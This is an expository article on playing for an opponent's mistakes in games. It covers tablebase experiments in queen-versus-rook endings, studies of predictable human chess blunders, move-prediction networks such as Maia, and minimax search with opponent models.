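Jansen's fifth rule describes a way to exploit an opponent without risk. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) uses tic-tac-toe to distinguish this kind of adaptation from the kind that can lose. The player has a model of the opponent that may be wrong. With probability *r*, the opponent plays as the model predicts. Otherwise, the opponent plays as well as possible against the player's strategy.

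The player has three possible lines:

- *Optimal*: open in the centre. The opponent replies in a corner, and the game is a draw.
- *Safe adaptation*: open in a corner, where the modelled opponent will choose a losing reply. A perfect opponent still only draws.
- *Risky adaptation*: when the opponent has opened in the centre, answer with a move that loses against perfect play, because the modelled opponent will then blunder and lose. A corner would have drawn.

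The expected scores are ½ for the optimal line, ½ + *r*/2 for the safe adaptation and *r* for the risky one. The safe adaptation is better than the optimal line if there is any chance that the model is right. The risky adaptation is better than the optimal line only if that chance is greater than ½. It is never better than the safe adaptation, and equals it only when the player is certain of the model.

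Both kinds appear in the small chess-like tree. A player who chooses Press over Trade adapts safely, while one who chooses Gamble risks losing. The distinction is clear because the game has perfect information and no randomness, so each move either keeps the draw or doesn't. For games with hidden information, such as poker, Milec and colleagues describe a continuous scale. A player can depart from the optimal strategy by any amount, and the further they depart, the easier they are to exploit.

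## What happened when perfect endgame databases played fallible opponents?

Much of the evidence on whether it helps to play for an opponent's mistakes comes from one chess ending, king and queen against king and rook. White, the side with the queen in what follows, can win nearly every position when it is to move. With best play it needs at most 31 moves to reach conversion, which here means capturing the rook or giving mate. Chess theorists traditionally considered the ending an easy win.

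Jansen analysed a full table of the ending and found several reasons why it is hard. White typically has 20 to 25 legal moves, of which 15 to 20 keep the win, but usually only one is the quickest. Of the positions that need more than two moves, over half need at least 19, which is too many to calculate at the board. Masters almost never give up the win, but they do lose time. A White move *loses* three moves if it leaves conversion three moves further off than the best move would. The defender's real hope is therefore the fifty-move rule. From the deepest positions, White needs 31 moves and has 50, so it can lose up to 19 and still convert in time.

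Human defenders rarely benefit from their opponents' errors, because they err too, whereas a defender with a tablebase does not. In the 24 master games that Jansen studied, White's errors lengthened the wins by a total of 177 moves, but the errors of the players with the rook shortened them by 200, and all of those players eventually resigned.

### Browne against Belle

In December 1978 Ken Thompson, who had just computed the table for this ending, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win it against the chess computer Belle. Browne had the queen, in a position 31 moves from conversion. He had 50 moves to win and two hours to think. Belle played only optimal moves, apparently picking at random when there were several.

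Haworth later checked both games against the table, move by move. In the first, Browne lost one move on move 6 and ten more between moves 17 and 22. After move 31 he had lost 14 and could still convert in time. Then he lost four on move 32 and two on move 33, which brought the total to 20, one too many. The players agreed to a draw on move 45, with conversion still 13 moves away.

Browne tried again eleven days later, after intensive preparation that included the computer's analysis of the first game. After one move by each side, the position was a mirror image of the one in the first game, and the two games ran in parallel until Browne's eighth move, including the same inaccuracy on move 6. This time he had lost only 16 moves by move 33, and he found a repeatable manoeuvre of two queen checks and a king move, which he played one rank further down the board each time. On move 44 he lost his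 nineteenth move and had none left to spare. He captured the rook on move 50.

Belle had no information about Browne, yet it drew one lost position and came within a move of drawing another. Jansen doubted that the preparation had made much difference, since Browne's progress in the two games looked alike until move 31. He also thought Browne was slightly lucky to reach the repeating pattern. It is unclear whether a defender that chose its moves with Browne in mind could have drawn both games.

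### Jansen's experiments

Jansen tried to find out with seven people and a program. Three of the people were players below expert level, two were experts with US ratings between 2000 and 2200, one was a national master and one an international master. The program was ChipTest, a tournament chess computer. All of them took the queen, against defenders that had the full table:

- *Random-optimal* picked any optimal move.
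- *Best-optimal* picked the optimal move that left White with the smallest proportion of optimal replies.
- Three *speculative* programs could also play inferior moves, conceding up to four moves, up to three, or only one.

The speculative programs looked two moves ahead for each side. They averaged over all of White's replies rather than assuming White would find the best one. Moves that people tend to like, such as checks and attacking moves, got more weight, and quiet moves that leave Black without a harmless reply got less. The later two programs also gave extra weight to threats and moves that left Black few reasonable answers. Each program then chose the move with the longest expected distance to conversion.

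Jansen measured the average number of moves White lost per turn. The *net* figure subtracts the moves the program conceded. At a net loss of 1, White gets no closer to winning, because the move lost each turn cancels the move played.

The first series compared best-optimal with the speculative program that could concede four moves. Four people and ChipTest played 14 games from positions 14 or 18 moves from conversion. The second series compared best-optimal and random-optimal with the speculative program that could concede three moves. The table gives the averages with and without ChipTest. The second-series results include the international master twice, before and after he studied the ending in books.

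| | White's loss per turn against optimal play | Against speculative play | Net of concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series, all | 0.99 | 1.36 | 0.94 |
| First series, people only | 1.07 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Second series, all | 0.95 | 1.28 | 0.99 |
| Second series, people only | 1.01 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

Speculative play clearly made the opponents err more, and in the first series the increase was statistically significant. But the program gave up 0.42 moves per turn and gained only about 0.38 from the extra errors. Without ChipTest, speculative play had a net gain of 0.03. That gain comes entirely from one of the weaker players, a strong Go player who lost 0.77 moves per turn against optimal play and a net 1.45 against speculative play. The other three people all did better, on net, against the speculative program than against the optimal one.

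The second series was about as close to a tie as the first. ChipTest gave the cleanest comparison, because it could play the same position several times without learning from it. From a position 18 moves deep, it lost 0.58 moves per turn against random-optimal, 0.67 against best-optimal and a net 0.72 against the speculative program. From one 14 moves deep, the figures were 0.73, 0.84 and 1.23. However, each figure comes from a single game, and ChipTest isn't human.

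Under Jansen's condition for speculative moves, conceding more than one move could not be expected to help in this ending, so the third speculative program conceded at most one. Only three people played against it. Two did worse than against random-optimal, but one of them made just 12 moves, and the other's score includes a blunder that threw away the win, with Jansen scoring the resulting draw as a win in 50. The third player, the international master after his studies, did slightly better against it than against random-optimal.

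All the samples are tiny. The first series contains about 225 moves by White, and many games stopped after ten or twenty moves. The human players won only two of their 36 games, while ChipTest won six of seven.

Jansen estimated that a cautious speculative program would differ from an optimal one in about one position in ten, or five times in a 50-move game, so short experiments could hardly show a significant net gain. He also knew that conceding moves leads the game towards positions of middling depth, where people make larger mistakes anyway, although he thought this effect too weak to explain the results. The speculative programs also used their guesses about human play both to decide when to concede and to choose between equally good moves. Because the second use is still optimal play, a gain from better tie-breaking could have offset a loss from the concessions.

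In one position, speculative play worked as Jansen had hoped. The program, in check from the international master, had two reasonable squares for its king. The better square left White 19 moves from conversion, with five equally quick replies. The other left White 18 moves away, but with only one quickest reply, a quiet king move that made no threat. The program chose the second square. The master attacked the rook with his queen instead and lost four moves, giving the program a net gain of three after the one it had conceded.

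In an article based on the experiments, Jansen (1993) concluded that speculative play "may lead to a better overall performance". The data support no stronger conclusion. They show that a program can make people err more often, but the net figure hardly changed, and only that figure matters to a defender trying to hold out until move 50.

### Haworth's fallible players

Haworth replaced the human opponents with artificial players, each with a competence *c* from 0 (random play) upwards. In the 2002 version of the model, a winning player chooses a move that leads to a position *d* moves from conversion with probability proportional to *d*^(−*c*). For a losing player, who wants to hold out, the probability is proportional to *d*^*c*.

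For example, suppose White has three moves, leading to positions 15, 16 and 18 moves from conversion.

| Competence | Leads to 15 | Leads to 16 | Leads to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% | 19% |
| 20 | 77% | 21% | 2% |

An observer can reverse the calculation to estimate a real player's competence from the moves played. Suppose White is equally likely to have competence 5 or 20. If White finds the best move, Bayes' rule raises the probability that White's competence is 20 from 50% to 0.77/(0.77 + 0.47), or 62%. If White plays the second-best move, that probability falls to 38%. The observer updates the probabilities again after each further move.

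Haworth did this for Browne, starting with equal probabilities for competences of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The estimate climbed during the accurate opening phase of each game, dropped sharply when Browne began to lose moves, and ended at a similar level in both games. Haworth then treated him as a player of competence 20 and asked what Belle could have done better.

On four turns of the second game, Belle had more than one optimal move. These moves were equally good against perfect play but not against Browne, and the best choice could depend on his competence. On move 10, for example, one rook move was harder for a player with a competence below about 6, and another was harder for anyone stronger. Belle picked the model's preferred move on only one of the four turns. Haworth estimated that choosing the preferred moves would have gained Belle 0.3 of a move. That is a small gain, but Browne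 won with no moves to spare, and losing one more would have given Belle a second draw.

The published version of 2003 replaces the model's separate formulas for winning and losing players with a single order of preference, from quick wins through draws to quick losses. It also formally extends the range of competence below zero, to players who prefer bad moves, and tests 51 levels of competence instead of six. The revised estimates of the gain from better tie-breaking are 0.71 of a move in the first game and 0.26 in the second.

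In both versions, Haworth thought it unlikely that Belle would have gained by playing inferior moves. Browne's record makes this plausible. He lost 0.6 moves per turn in the first game and 0.38 in the second, while an inferior move by Belle would have conceded at least one whole move. Belle would have gained on the next turn only if the concession raised Browne's expected loss by more than one move, to well over twice its usual level. A gain would be easier to achieve if the harder position kept causing him trouble for several turns, but Haworth's calculation covers only the next reply.

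The chess programmer Rafael Andrist built the model into his program Wilhelm. In *Model Endgame Analysis*, Haworth and Andrist used it to play 2,000 games between a player of competence 20 and a perfect defender, from Browne's two starting positions and without the fifty-move rule. The player took 96 moves on average to convert, with a range of 37 to 395. With the fifty-move rule, the theory gives such a player about a 13% chance of winning from a position 31 moves deep. By that estimate, Browne was rather lucky to win one of his two games.

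The simulations also show that a single game gives only a rough estimate of a player's competence. The true value was always 20, but the estimate at the end of a game ranged from 15 to 41. Even a two-point error matters, since a player of competence 22 would need only 74 moves on average. Still, the advice for Belle seems fairly robust. Haworth and Andrist reported that a program choosing its moves based on Browne's estimated competence would never have played an inferior move in either game.

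These results agree with Jansen's more than they seem to, since Jansen also found no clear net gain from concessions. But the two model the opponent differently. Haworth's model players choose moves by distance alone, so they have no preference for checks or threats. In the position where the international master went wrong, Haworth's model recommends the concession only against players of competence below 2.7, yet the master made the kind of mistake that Jansen's weights were meant to predict. The published model allows such weights, but the analysis of Browne used them only to exclude moves that gave up the win. The analysis is therefore evidence against speculation based on distance alone, but it doesn't settle whether speculation would help with a better model of human habits.

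Competence near 2.7 is plausible for a strong player in a hurry. Haworth and Andrist also analysed a rapid tie-break game from 2001 in which Peter Svidler had the queen against Boris Gelfand's rook and both players were very short of time. Svidler lost 79 moves over 50 turns and failed to win, although Gelfand gave back 37. They estimated Svidler's competence at 4.1. Haworth expected speculative play to have more potential in fast games like this one, and in deeper endings.

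### Choosing among draws

Queen against rook is a won ending, so the table's distances rank most of the moves, but a drawn ending has no such distances. In *Deeper model endgame analysis*, Andrist and Haworth extended their calculations to two bishops against a knight, another mostly theoretical case. They found that a player of competence 20 would need 3,444 moves on average from a position 31 moves deep. They left for later the experiment that matters most for drawn games, in which a perfect attacker tries to beat a fallible defender from a drawn position.

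Jonathan Schaeffer's checkers program Chinook had already run into this problem. Its endgame databases could identify a draw but not which draw was harder for the opponent. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2015) reports that Schaeffer made Chinook run small searches in these positions with its ordinary heuristic evaluation. For positions a database covers, programmers can also build the Guided player, which uses an engine to choose among the perfect moves.

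Lorenz (2006) improved on the 2004 paper *Beyond Optimal Play in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* with a more specialized search. He had observed that database programs do not do well in tournaments against strong but imperfect human players. His algorithm has the exact value of every position but still looks ahead to find where an opponent without those values is likely to go wrong, because the shape of the game tree below a position determines how hard it is to find a correct reply.

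The theory behind this probably goes back to *Error analysis in minimax trees*, which measures how well a position's value withstands mistakes in judging the positions at the end of a search. It counts the *leaf-disjoint* strategies that prove the value, meaning strategies that share no end positions. In *Error Propagation in Game Trees*, Doerr and Lorenz (2006) extended the model to games with dice.

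Suppose a database program has two drawing moves. The first lets the opponent hold the draw with either of two plans, while the second leaves only one plan that works. If the opponent misjudges each plan 10% of the time, independently, they will reject both plans 1% of the time after the first move and reject the only good plan 10% of the time after the second. The second move therefore gives the program better winning chances, although both moves have the same value. Lorenz called his experimental results encouraging.

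Gévay and Danner measured the benefit in Nine Men's Morris, a game that ends in a draw under perfect play. Each player places nine stones, slides them along lines, and removes an opponent's stone whenever they get three in a row. A perfect program that chose at random among drawing moves often only drew, even against novices, because it kept getting into poor positions, as the player Random did.

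Gévay and Danner therefore ranked the draws. They grouped positions by the number of stones on each side and rated each group by how many of its positions are won, with draws counting half. They then worked backwards through the game, as when building an ordinary database, but with many grades of draw between a win and a loss. Their program never loses a drawn position, and it plays towards the highest-rated group it can reach, such as six stones against three. A second version ranked the groups by the difference in stones.

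All three programs played against a conventional search program in matches of at least 200 games. The table shows how often the perfect player won.

| Positions the opponent searched per move | Random choice among draws | Ranked by proportion of wins | Ranked by stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000–200,000 | 17% | 57% | 52% |
| 200,000–400,000 | 21% | 42% | 51% |
| 400,000–800,000 | 17% | 28% | 36% |
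| 800,000–1,600,000 | 12% | 25% | 32% |

The simpler ranking did better against all but the weakest opponent. Both rankings beat random choice every time, but their advantage was smaller against opponents that searched further.

On a website where people normally play each other, the program without rankings won 11 of 47 games against players titled "master", while the version that ranked draws by the proportion of wins won 18 of 36. A difference that large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred comparisons, though the two programs may not have met equally strong masters. The ranked version also won 6 of 19 games against the site's strongest player.

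Gévay and Danner also tried choosing the drawing move that left the opponent the fewest correct replies, but this made no significant difference. Jansen's best-optimal program used a similar rule to choose among equally good defences in a lost ending. A position with one correct reply may be easy if that reply is obvious, and the danger passes once the opponent finds it. An advantage in stones lasts longer, so the opponent has to keep finding good moves for the rest of the game.

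## How predictable are human mistakes, and do strong players count on them?

Playing for a mistake makes sense only if the player can predict roughly where the opponent will make one. The experiments with queen against rook involved only a handful of people, too few to show how human errors depend on the position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied millions of decisions in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They took every position with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They used a tablebase to find the exact value of each legal move.

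They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the position's game-theoretic value for the mover, and excluded lost positions, where a blunder is impossible. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by the tournament players. For the amateurs, they concentrated on games with three minutes a side.

### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty mainly by the share of legal moves that are blunders, written β. A player who moved at random would blunder with probability β. Real players do far better, and a simple formula describes them fairly well. Suppose a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The player then blunders with probability

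β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β)

The best fit is a *c* of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players.

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs' blunder rate | Tournament players' blunder rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

Whether players blundered depended more on the position than on their skill. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the available moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. Among the amateurs, raising that share by 20 percentage points increased the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Extra time made little difference once a player had more than about ten seconds left.

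Anderson and colleagues compared the three influences directly by training a program on 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, and testing how often it correctly classified them as blunders or not.

| What the program knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| β alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
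| Everything | 75% |

The full set of difficulty measures also counts the blunders available to the opponent on the next turn. When only one move was sound, players went wrong more often if the wrong moves were hard for the opponent to punish, presumably because the punishment was also hard to foresee. In an online quiz, 720 people guessed which of two positions had led to a blunder. They were right 69% of the time, and the program was right 79% of the time.

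Skill still matters when the position stays the same. In 25 positions with more than 500 recorded blunders each, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. But in a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and risked a draw at worst, so a deliberate gamble can't explain the result. An opponent model in which every mistake becomes rarer as ratings rise would be wrong about these positions.

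Epsilon-chess measures danger similarly, which gave the wrong result in the example of the captured queen. The measure seems more reliable in these endings. Even where only one move was sound, players blundered more often when they had more alternatives. However, obvious recaptures are probably rarer with six pieces on the board than with thirty.

An accuracy of 75% is also less useful in a game, where blunders are rarer than in the test, in which they made up half of the decisions. Suppose an opponent blunders on 5% of moves, and the program is right 75% of the time about blunders and sound moves alike. By Bayes' rule, the opponent then blunders in 14% of the positions where the program predicts a blunder, and in 2% of the others. That difference would help a player choose between two drawing moves, but 14% is far too low to justify a trap that loses when it fails.

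### Programs that predict human moves

A player setting a trap needs to know how likely the opponent is to make a mistake and which mistake is likely. Maia, a set of nine neural networks released in 2020, predicts human chess moves rather than trying to find the best ones. Each network learned from Lichess games by players in a different rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900.

The usual test is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a system correctly predicts the human's move. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) uses it to evaluate Allie, a model that also predicts how long people think and when they resign.

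*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the nine networks with one that takes the current position and both players' ratings as input. The paper compares this network with Stockfish and three of the original networks.

| Players' ratings | Stockfish | Best of the three Maia networks | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600–2000 | 39.8% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
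| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

Stockfish isn't designed to imitate people, yet its moves match those of strong players more often than those of weak ones, because strong players choose more good moves. Part of every model's accuracy also comes from predicting good moves, which doesn't help a player who is hoping for a mistake.

Two models from 2026 also use information about how the game has gone. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts a player's move from the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. They tested it on 884,049 positions from online blitz games, leaving out the openings and the moves after a player first had less than 30 seconds left. Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 55.9% for the best version of Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

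*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) used the last 20 moves, both players' ratings and the clock to predict human moves. On slower online games, its accuracy rose from 49.5% for players rated below 1100 to 57.4% for those between 1900 and 1999, then fell to 56.8% above 2000. Without the clock and the earlier moves, its average accuracy fell from 55.2% to 47.6%. That is below Maia-2's reported accuracy, so some of the gain from these inputs may come from compensating for a model that was weak without them. In a smaller version of Maia-3, adding the earlier positions raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

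Maia-3 improved most at predicting very strong players, where it beat earlier models without search by up to five percentage points. For weaker players, accuracy seems to level off near 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak play is simple enough to model but too inconsistent to predict much better. No model can reach 100%, since the same person may play different moves in the same position.

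Blunders are harder to predict than ordinary moves. Tang and colleagues found that every model they tested generally became less accurate as the quality of the human's move fell. Maia-2 usually gave the move played a higher probability than the original Maia did, and the improvement was especially clear for moves that reduced the player's expected score by at least 10%. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, and says all earlier models share this limitation. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports that the original Maia project used a separate network to identify blunders.

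Move-matching accuracy is a poor test of whether a model is useful for setting traps. Suppose players in some position choose a sound move 60% of the time and one particular blunder 30% of the time. A model that ranks the sound move as most likely is correct, even though it never picks the blunder. A trap-setter needs the model to also give the blunder a probability near 30%. These models give every legal move a probability, and their training rewards realistic probabilities, so they don't necessarily underestimate rare moves. To check, researchers would have to collect the blunders that a model rated at 30% and count how often people played them.

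### Is the player closest to the engine the strongest?

Strong players often depart from an engine's choice, and Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, asked when this makes their play worse. The study used 106,391 moves from tournament games between players rated at least 2500, leaving out each player's first 15 moves. In every position, a shallow-searching version of Stockfish, playing at about 2700, also chose a move. A much stronger version then graded that move and the human's. The two moves received the same grade in 60% of the positions.

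Zegners and colleagues found that players ahead by more than half a pawn were 7.9 percentage points more likely than players in roughly level positions to choose a move that graded below the engine's. Players behind by more than half a pawn were 3.1 points more likely than those in level positions to choose a move that graded above the engine's, and 2.5 points less likely to choose one that graded below it. But when the researchers counted the size of the errors as well as their number, players who were behind did slightly worse than those in level positions.

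The study suggests that the side ahead may play more sloppily because it chooses safer or simpler moves. If so, the grades understate how well these players are doing, since simplifying leaves fewer chances to blunder. The study can't show whether the lower-graded moves led to worse results, because it grades individual moves and doesn't track how the games ended.

In complicated positions, players were more likely to beat the engine but also more likely to do worse than it. Quick decisions were associated with better moves on average, and Anderson and colleagues also found that players blundered more on moves they had spent longer on, even in the same position. People probably think longest when they don't know what to do, so these findings don't show that playing faster would help.

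Simple measures of a player's skill count how often the player chooses the engine's first move, or average the player's errors. Regan, whose rule for turning average error into a rating came up earlier, points out in his class notes (*CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, University at Buffalo, 2025) that these measures ignore how hard the positions were and whether the opponents made them hard. He compares this to judging a baseball player without asking whether the home ballpark is small and the wind blows out.

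The distortion could be large enough to make an amateur look stronger than a tournament player when judged by errors alone. At the blunder rates above, a tournament player who faces only positions where 90% of the moves are blunders would go wrong 8% of the time, while an amateur who faces only positions where half the moves are blunders would go wrong 6% of the time. A player who is good at creating difficult positions may also score poorly on accuracy, because those positions are often difficult for both sides.

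Correcting for difficulty requires a model of what players of a given strength would do in the same positions. Regan's model has two main settings for each player, sensitivity and consistency. He chooses them so that the model matches how often the player picks the engine's first move and the size of the player's average error.

The grading engine also limits what these measures can show. At the search depths Regan uses, major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, so even an excellent player would often choose a different move from the grading engine's. His analysis has a strength of about 3100 to 3200, and he warns that estimates above 3100 need other evidence. Analysis at this level can usually separate humans from computers, but it can't measure how close the best engines are to perfect play.

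### Do strong players aim for their opponents' mistakes?

Anderson and colleagues left open whether stronger players also steer their opponents into positions where blunders are likely. Some indirect evidence suggests that players adapt only a little to their opponents in a given position. When Tang and colleagues changed the mover's rating in Maia-2, the predicted move changed in up to 22% of positions, compared with at most 6% when they changed the opponent's rating. Zegners and colleagues found that the opponent's remaining time had no significant effect on the quality of a player's moves, although an opponent short of time is more likely to err.

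Neither result rules out deliberate traps. Maia-2 puts everyone rated above 2000 in one group, which may hide the habits of the very best players. The other study gives two equally good moves the same grade, so it would not detect a grandmaster choosing the trickier one. Players can also choose an opening with the opponent in mind before the game starts.

In the best-known claim of this kind, Richard Réti, a leading player of the next generation, argued that Emanuel Lasker deliberately chose inferior moves to make particular opponents uncomfortable. Lasker denied it, and most later writers believe him. Andrew Soltis and John Watson point out that much of what puzzled Lasker's contemporaries is now normal. Modern players also give up material for a better position, complicate the game before a small disadvantage grows, and settle for a practical move instead of continuing to search for the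 best one.

The usual example is Lasker's game against José Raúl Capablanca at St Petersburg in 1914. Lasker needed a win but chose the Exchange Variation of the Ruy Lopez, an opening with a peaceful reputation, and won. Some writers saw the choice as psychological, since Capablanca wanted a quiet game and the opening requires Black to play actively. Vladimir Kramnik, a later world champion, credited Lasker's understanding of the position instead. Even if Lasker chose the opening with Capablanca in mind, this would not support Réti, because the Exchange Variation is sound.

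Réti's claim is true only if Lasker knew that a move was inferior and played it anyway because of his opponent. An engine can show that a move was inferior, but not that Lasker knew it. His wins can't settle the question either, because a provocation that failed would look like an ordinary mistake.

Players also have their own reasons for rejecting an engine's choice. The grandmaster Jon Speelman advises players to choose moves they want to play unless the opponent can clearly refute them. In *Energy and matter*, Speelman (2020) argues that they will do better this way than with theoretically superior moves they dislike. This helps players avoid their own mistakes without having to predict the opponent's.

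### Gukesh against Sindarov

The world championship match of November and December 2026 shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. After four draws, Sindarov won the fifth game when Gukesh offered a queen trade that led to a lost rook ending, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026). Sindarov won again with Black the next day in a much riskier game. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) reports that the game drew comparisons with Garry Kasparov's attacking style.

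Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) describes Sindarov's opening, the Hyperaccelerated Dragon, as a risky attempt to surprise Gukesh. Some consider it inferior for Black at the highest level. Gukesh answered with one of the sharpest lines and later spent almost 24 minutes on one move. Prokerala's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports that Sindarov came out of the opening with a slight advantage.

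On move 13, Sindarov made an exchange sacrifice, giving up a rook for a knight. Lichess judged it sound, although he had a safer alternative, and Prokerala reported that his position improved. If they are right, the boldest move of the game did not weaken his position. These are commentators' judgements rather than engine scores, and engines can evaluate such sacrifices differently. When Speelman checked one by Sergey Karjakin, the engine Houdini rated it favourably, but Komodo and Fritz did not.

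Three moves later, Sindarov made his clearest concession when he miscalculated a long line and let Gukesh equalize. Soon afterwards, the players could have drawn by repeating moves. A draw would have suited Sindarov, who was a point ahead in the match, but he played on. Both were short of time, Gukesh more so. Gukesh made a mistake on move 21, blundered on move 23 and resigned two moves later.

Declining the repetition resembles Press in the small tree more than Gamble, because it kept a level game going and gave both players more chances to err. Sindarov may have counted on Gukesh's shortage of time, or he may have liked his position. His win doesn't show which. The miscalculation on move 16 shows that an inferior move by a strong player isn't always a trap.

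Gukesh was two points behind in the ninth game, the draw mentioned in the first section, so he had a clearer reason to take risks. According to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 9* (2026), he chose the Modern Defence to create winning chances with Black, but Sindarov missed chances to win. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) reported on 6 December that Gukesh missed an opportunity in the tenth game for his largest advantage of the match. That game was also drawn, leaving Sindarov ahead 6–4 with four games to play.

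## How does a program search with a model of its opponent?

Gukesh and Sindarov can judge from experience where a rival is likely to make a mistake, but a program needs a rule for this, and ordinary chess engines don't have one.

Programs apply minimax to their own estimates of positions a limited number of plies ahead, as if the opponent shared those estimates. According to Beal's *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999), the mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested this method in 1948, and it worked quite well even with crude estimates only a few moves ahead.

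Unlike true minimax, this search guarantees nothing. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, points out that the engine takes maxima and minima of estimates, which is different from estimating the minimax value. Suppose White has two moves, both worth 0.5, and the engine independently estimates each at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 0.6 three times out of four, so the engine scores the position at 0.55 on average, even though each estimate averages 0.5.

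### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Around 1980, Beal and the computer scientist Dana Nau each tried to calculate how much a program gains from searching deeper, and both found that deeper search should make it play worse.

In Beal's simplest model, every position is a win or a loss for the player to move and offers the same number of moves. The evaluation is wrong with a small probability *p*, whatever the position. With two moves per position, the share of lost positions stays the same at every level if it is 38%. Looking one ply ahead then gives three cases:

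- In 38% of positions, both moves lose. The program misjudges the position if it misreads either move, which has a probability of about 2*p*.
- In 47%, one move wins. The program misjudges the position if it misreads that move, with a probability of about *p*.
- In 15%, both moves win. The program would have to misread both, which almost never happens.

The total is 0.38 × 2*p* + 0.47 × *p*, or about 1.24*p*. A one-ply search is therefore wrong 24% more often than the evaluation alone, and each additional ply raises the error rate by another 24%. If the evaluation is wrong in one of every 1,000 positions, a ten-ply search is wrong in about eight.

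Nau found the same effect, which researchers call *pathology*, in a game that Judea Pearl had devised. The players start with a square board randomly filled with ones and zeros. One player cuts it vertically and keeps one part, the other cuts that part horizontally and keeps one part, and they continue until a single square remains. The second player wins if that square holds a 1, and otherwise the first player wins. Counting the ones is a fairly accurate way to evaluate a board, particularly a small one. But on large enough boards, Nau found cases where looking further ahead made a correct decision less likely. Pearl calculated that an evaluation would have to become over 50% more accurate with each extra level of search to prevent this.

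Both results depend on neighbouring positions having unrelated values. When Nau filled the board so that neighbouring positions tended to be about equally good, the pathology disappeared. Abramson removed it with an evaluation that counted ones but also recognized some forced wins, such as a complete row of ones. This improved evaluation was not pathological in any of the tested cases where counting ones alone was. It also helped in a smaller game without pathology, where a player who could see 10 of the 12 levels from the first turn won 66 games in 100 by counting ones and 90 with the improved evaluation.

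### Why ordinary engines still beat people

Chess positions one move apart are usually alike. For example, a player with twice as much material is still far ahead after most moves. When Beal added this clustering of similar positions to the model, search improved the evaluations, and the benefit grew with depth. Beal also checked the ending of king and pawn against king, for which a complete database exists, and found enough clustering for search to help.

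Kaindl adds in *Minimaxing* that an engine mostly searches bad moves, so most of the positions where it stops are lopsided enough that counting the pieces shows who is winning. Few of the stopping positions are finished games (usually fewer than one in 1,000 in one program's searches), but finding a forced win of a rook gives nearly as much certainty as finding mate.

Ken Thompson measured the benefit of deeper search with versions of Belle that searched from three to eight plies. Their ratings rose with depth from 1091 to 2320, or about 250 points per ply, and the eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version 16½–3½.

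People don't share the engine's evaluations, but searching as if they did rarely hurts the engine. If a person plays a worse reply than the engine predicted, the engine gets a better position than it predicted and searches again from there. It misses only the chance to provoke extra mistakes. Most people make plenty without provocation, and an engine that punishes nearly all of them and makes hardly any of its own will win without provoking more. An opponent model is more useful when unprovoked mistakes aren't enough, as in a lost position or against someone who rarely errs.

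### Weighting the replies by the opponent's strength

The methods for using such a model are easiest to compare on one small example. White has two moves, and Black has two replies to each. Black misjudges the position after B, and the last column shows what Black believes each reply is worth to White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Worth to White | Black's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
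| A | second | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | first | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | second | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Minimax scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.2, so it picks A.

Reibman and Ballard (1983), in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, replaced minimax's minimum over the opponent's replies with a weighted average. Their program ranks the replies from best to worst for the opponent and gives the reply ranked *r* a probability proportional to (1 − *s*)^(*r* − 1), where *s* is the opponent's strength, between 0 and 1. With three replies, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14% at a strength of 0.5, and 90%, 9% and 1% at 0.9. The position's score is the average of the replies' scores, weighted by these probabilities. The program finds this score with a search procedure by Ballard (1983).

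In the example, a Black player with strength 0.5 plays the better reply two-thirds of the time, so A is worth 0.53 and B 0.43. B would be better only if Black chose the second reply more than half the time. That can't happen in this model because the best reply is always the most likely one, so the method can account for a weak opponent but not for a mistake that is more tempting than the best reply.

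In *Nosce Hostem*, a thesis on opponent models, Donkers (2003) found two other faults. The probabilities depend only on rank, so a second-best move that loses the queen is as likely as one that is almost as good as the best. The scores used for ranking also include the opponent's later mistakes, so the model describes a player who knows exactly which errors they will make and plans around them, but still makes them.

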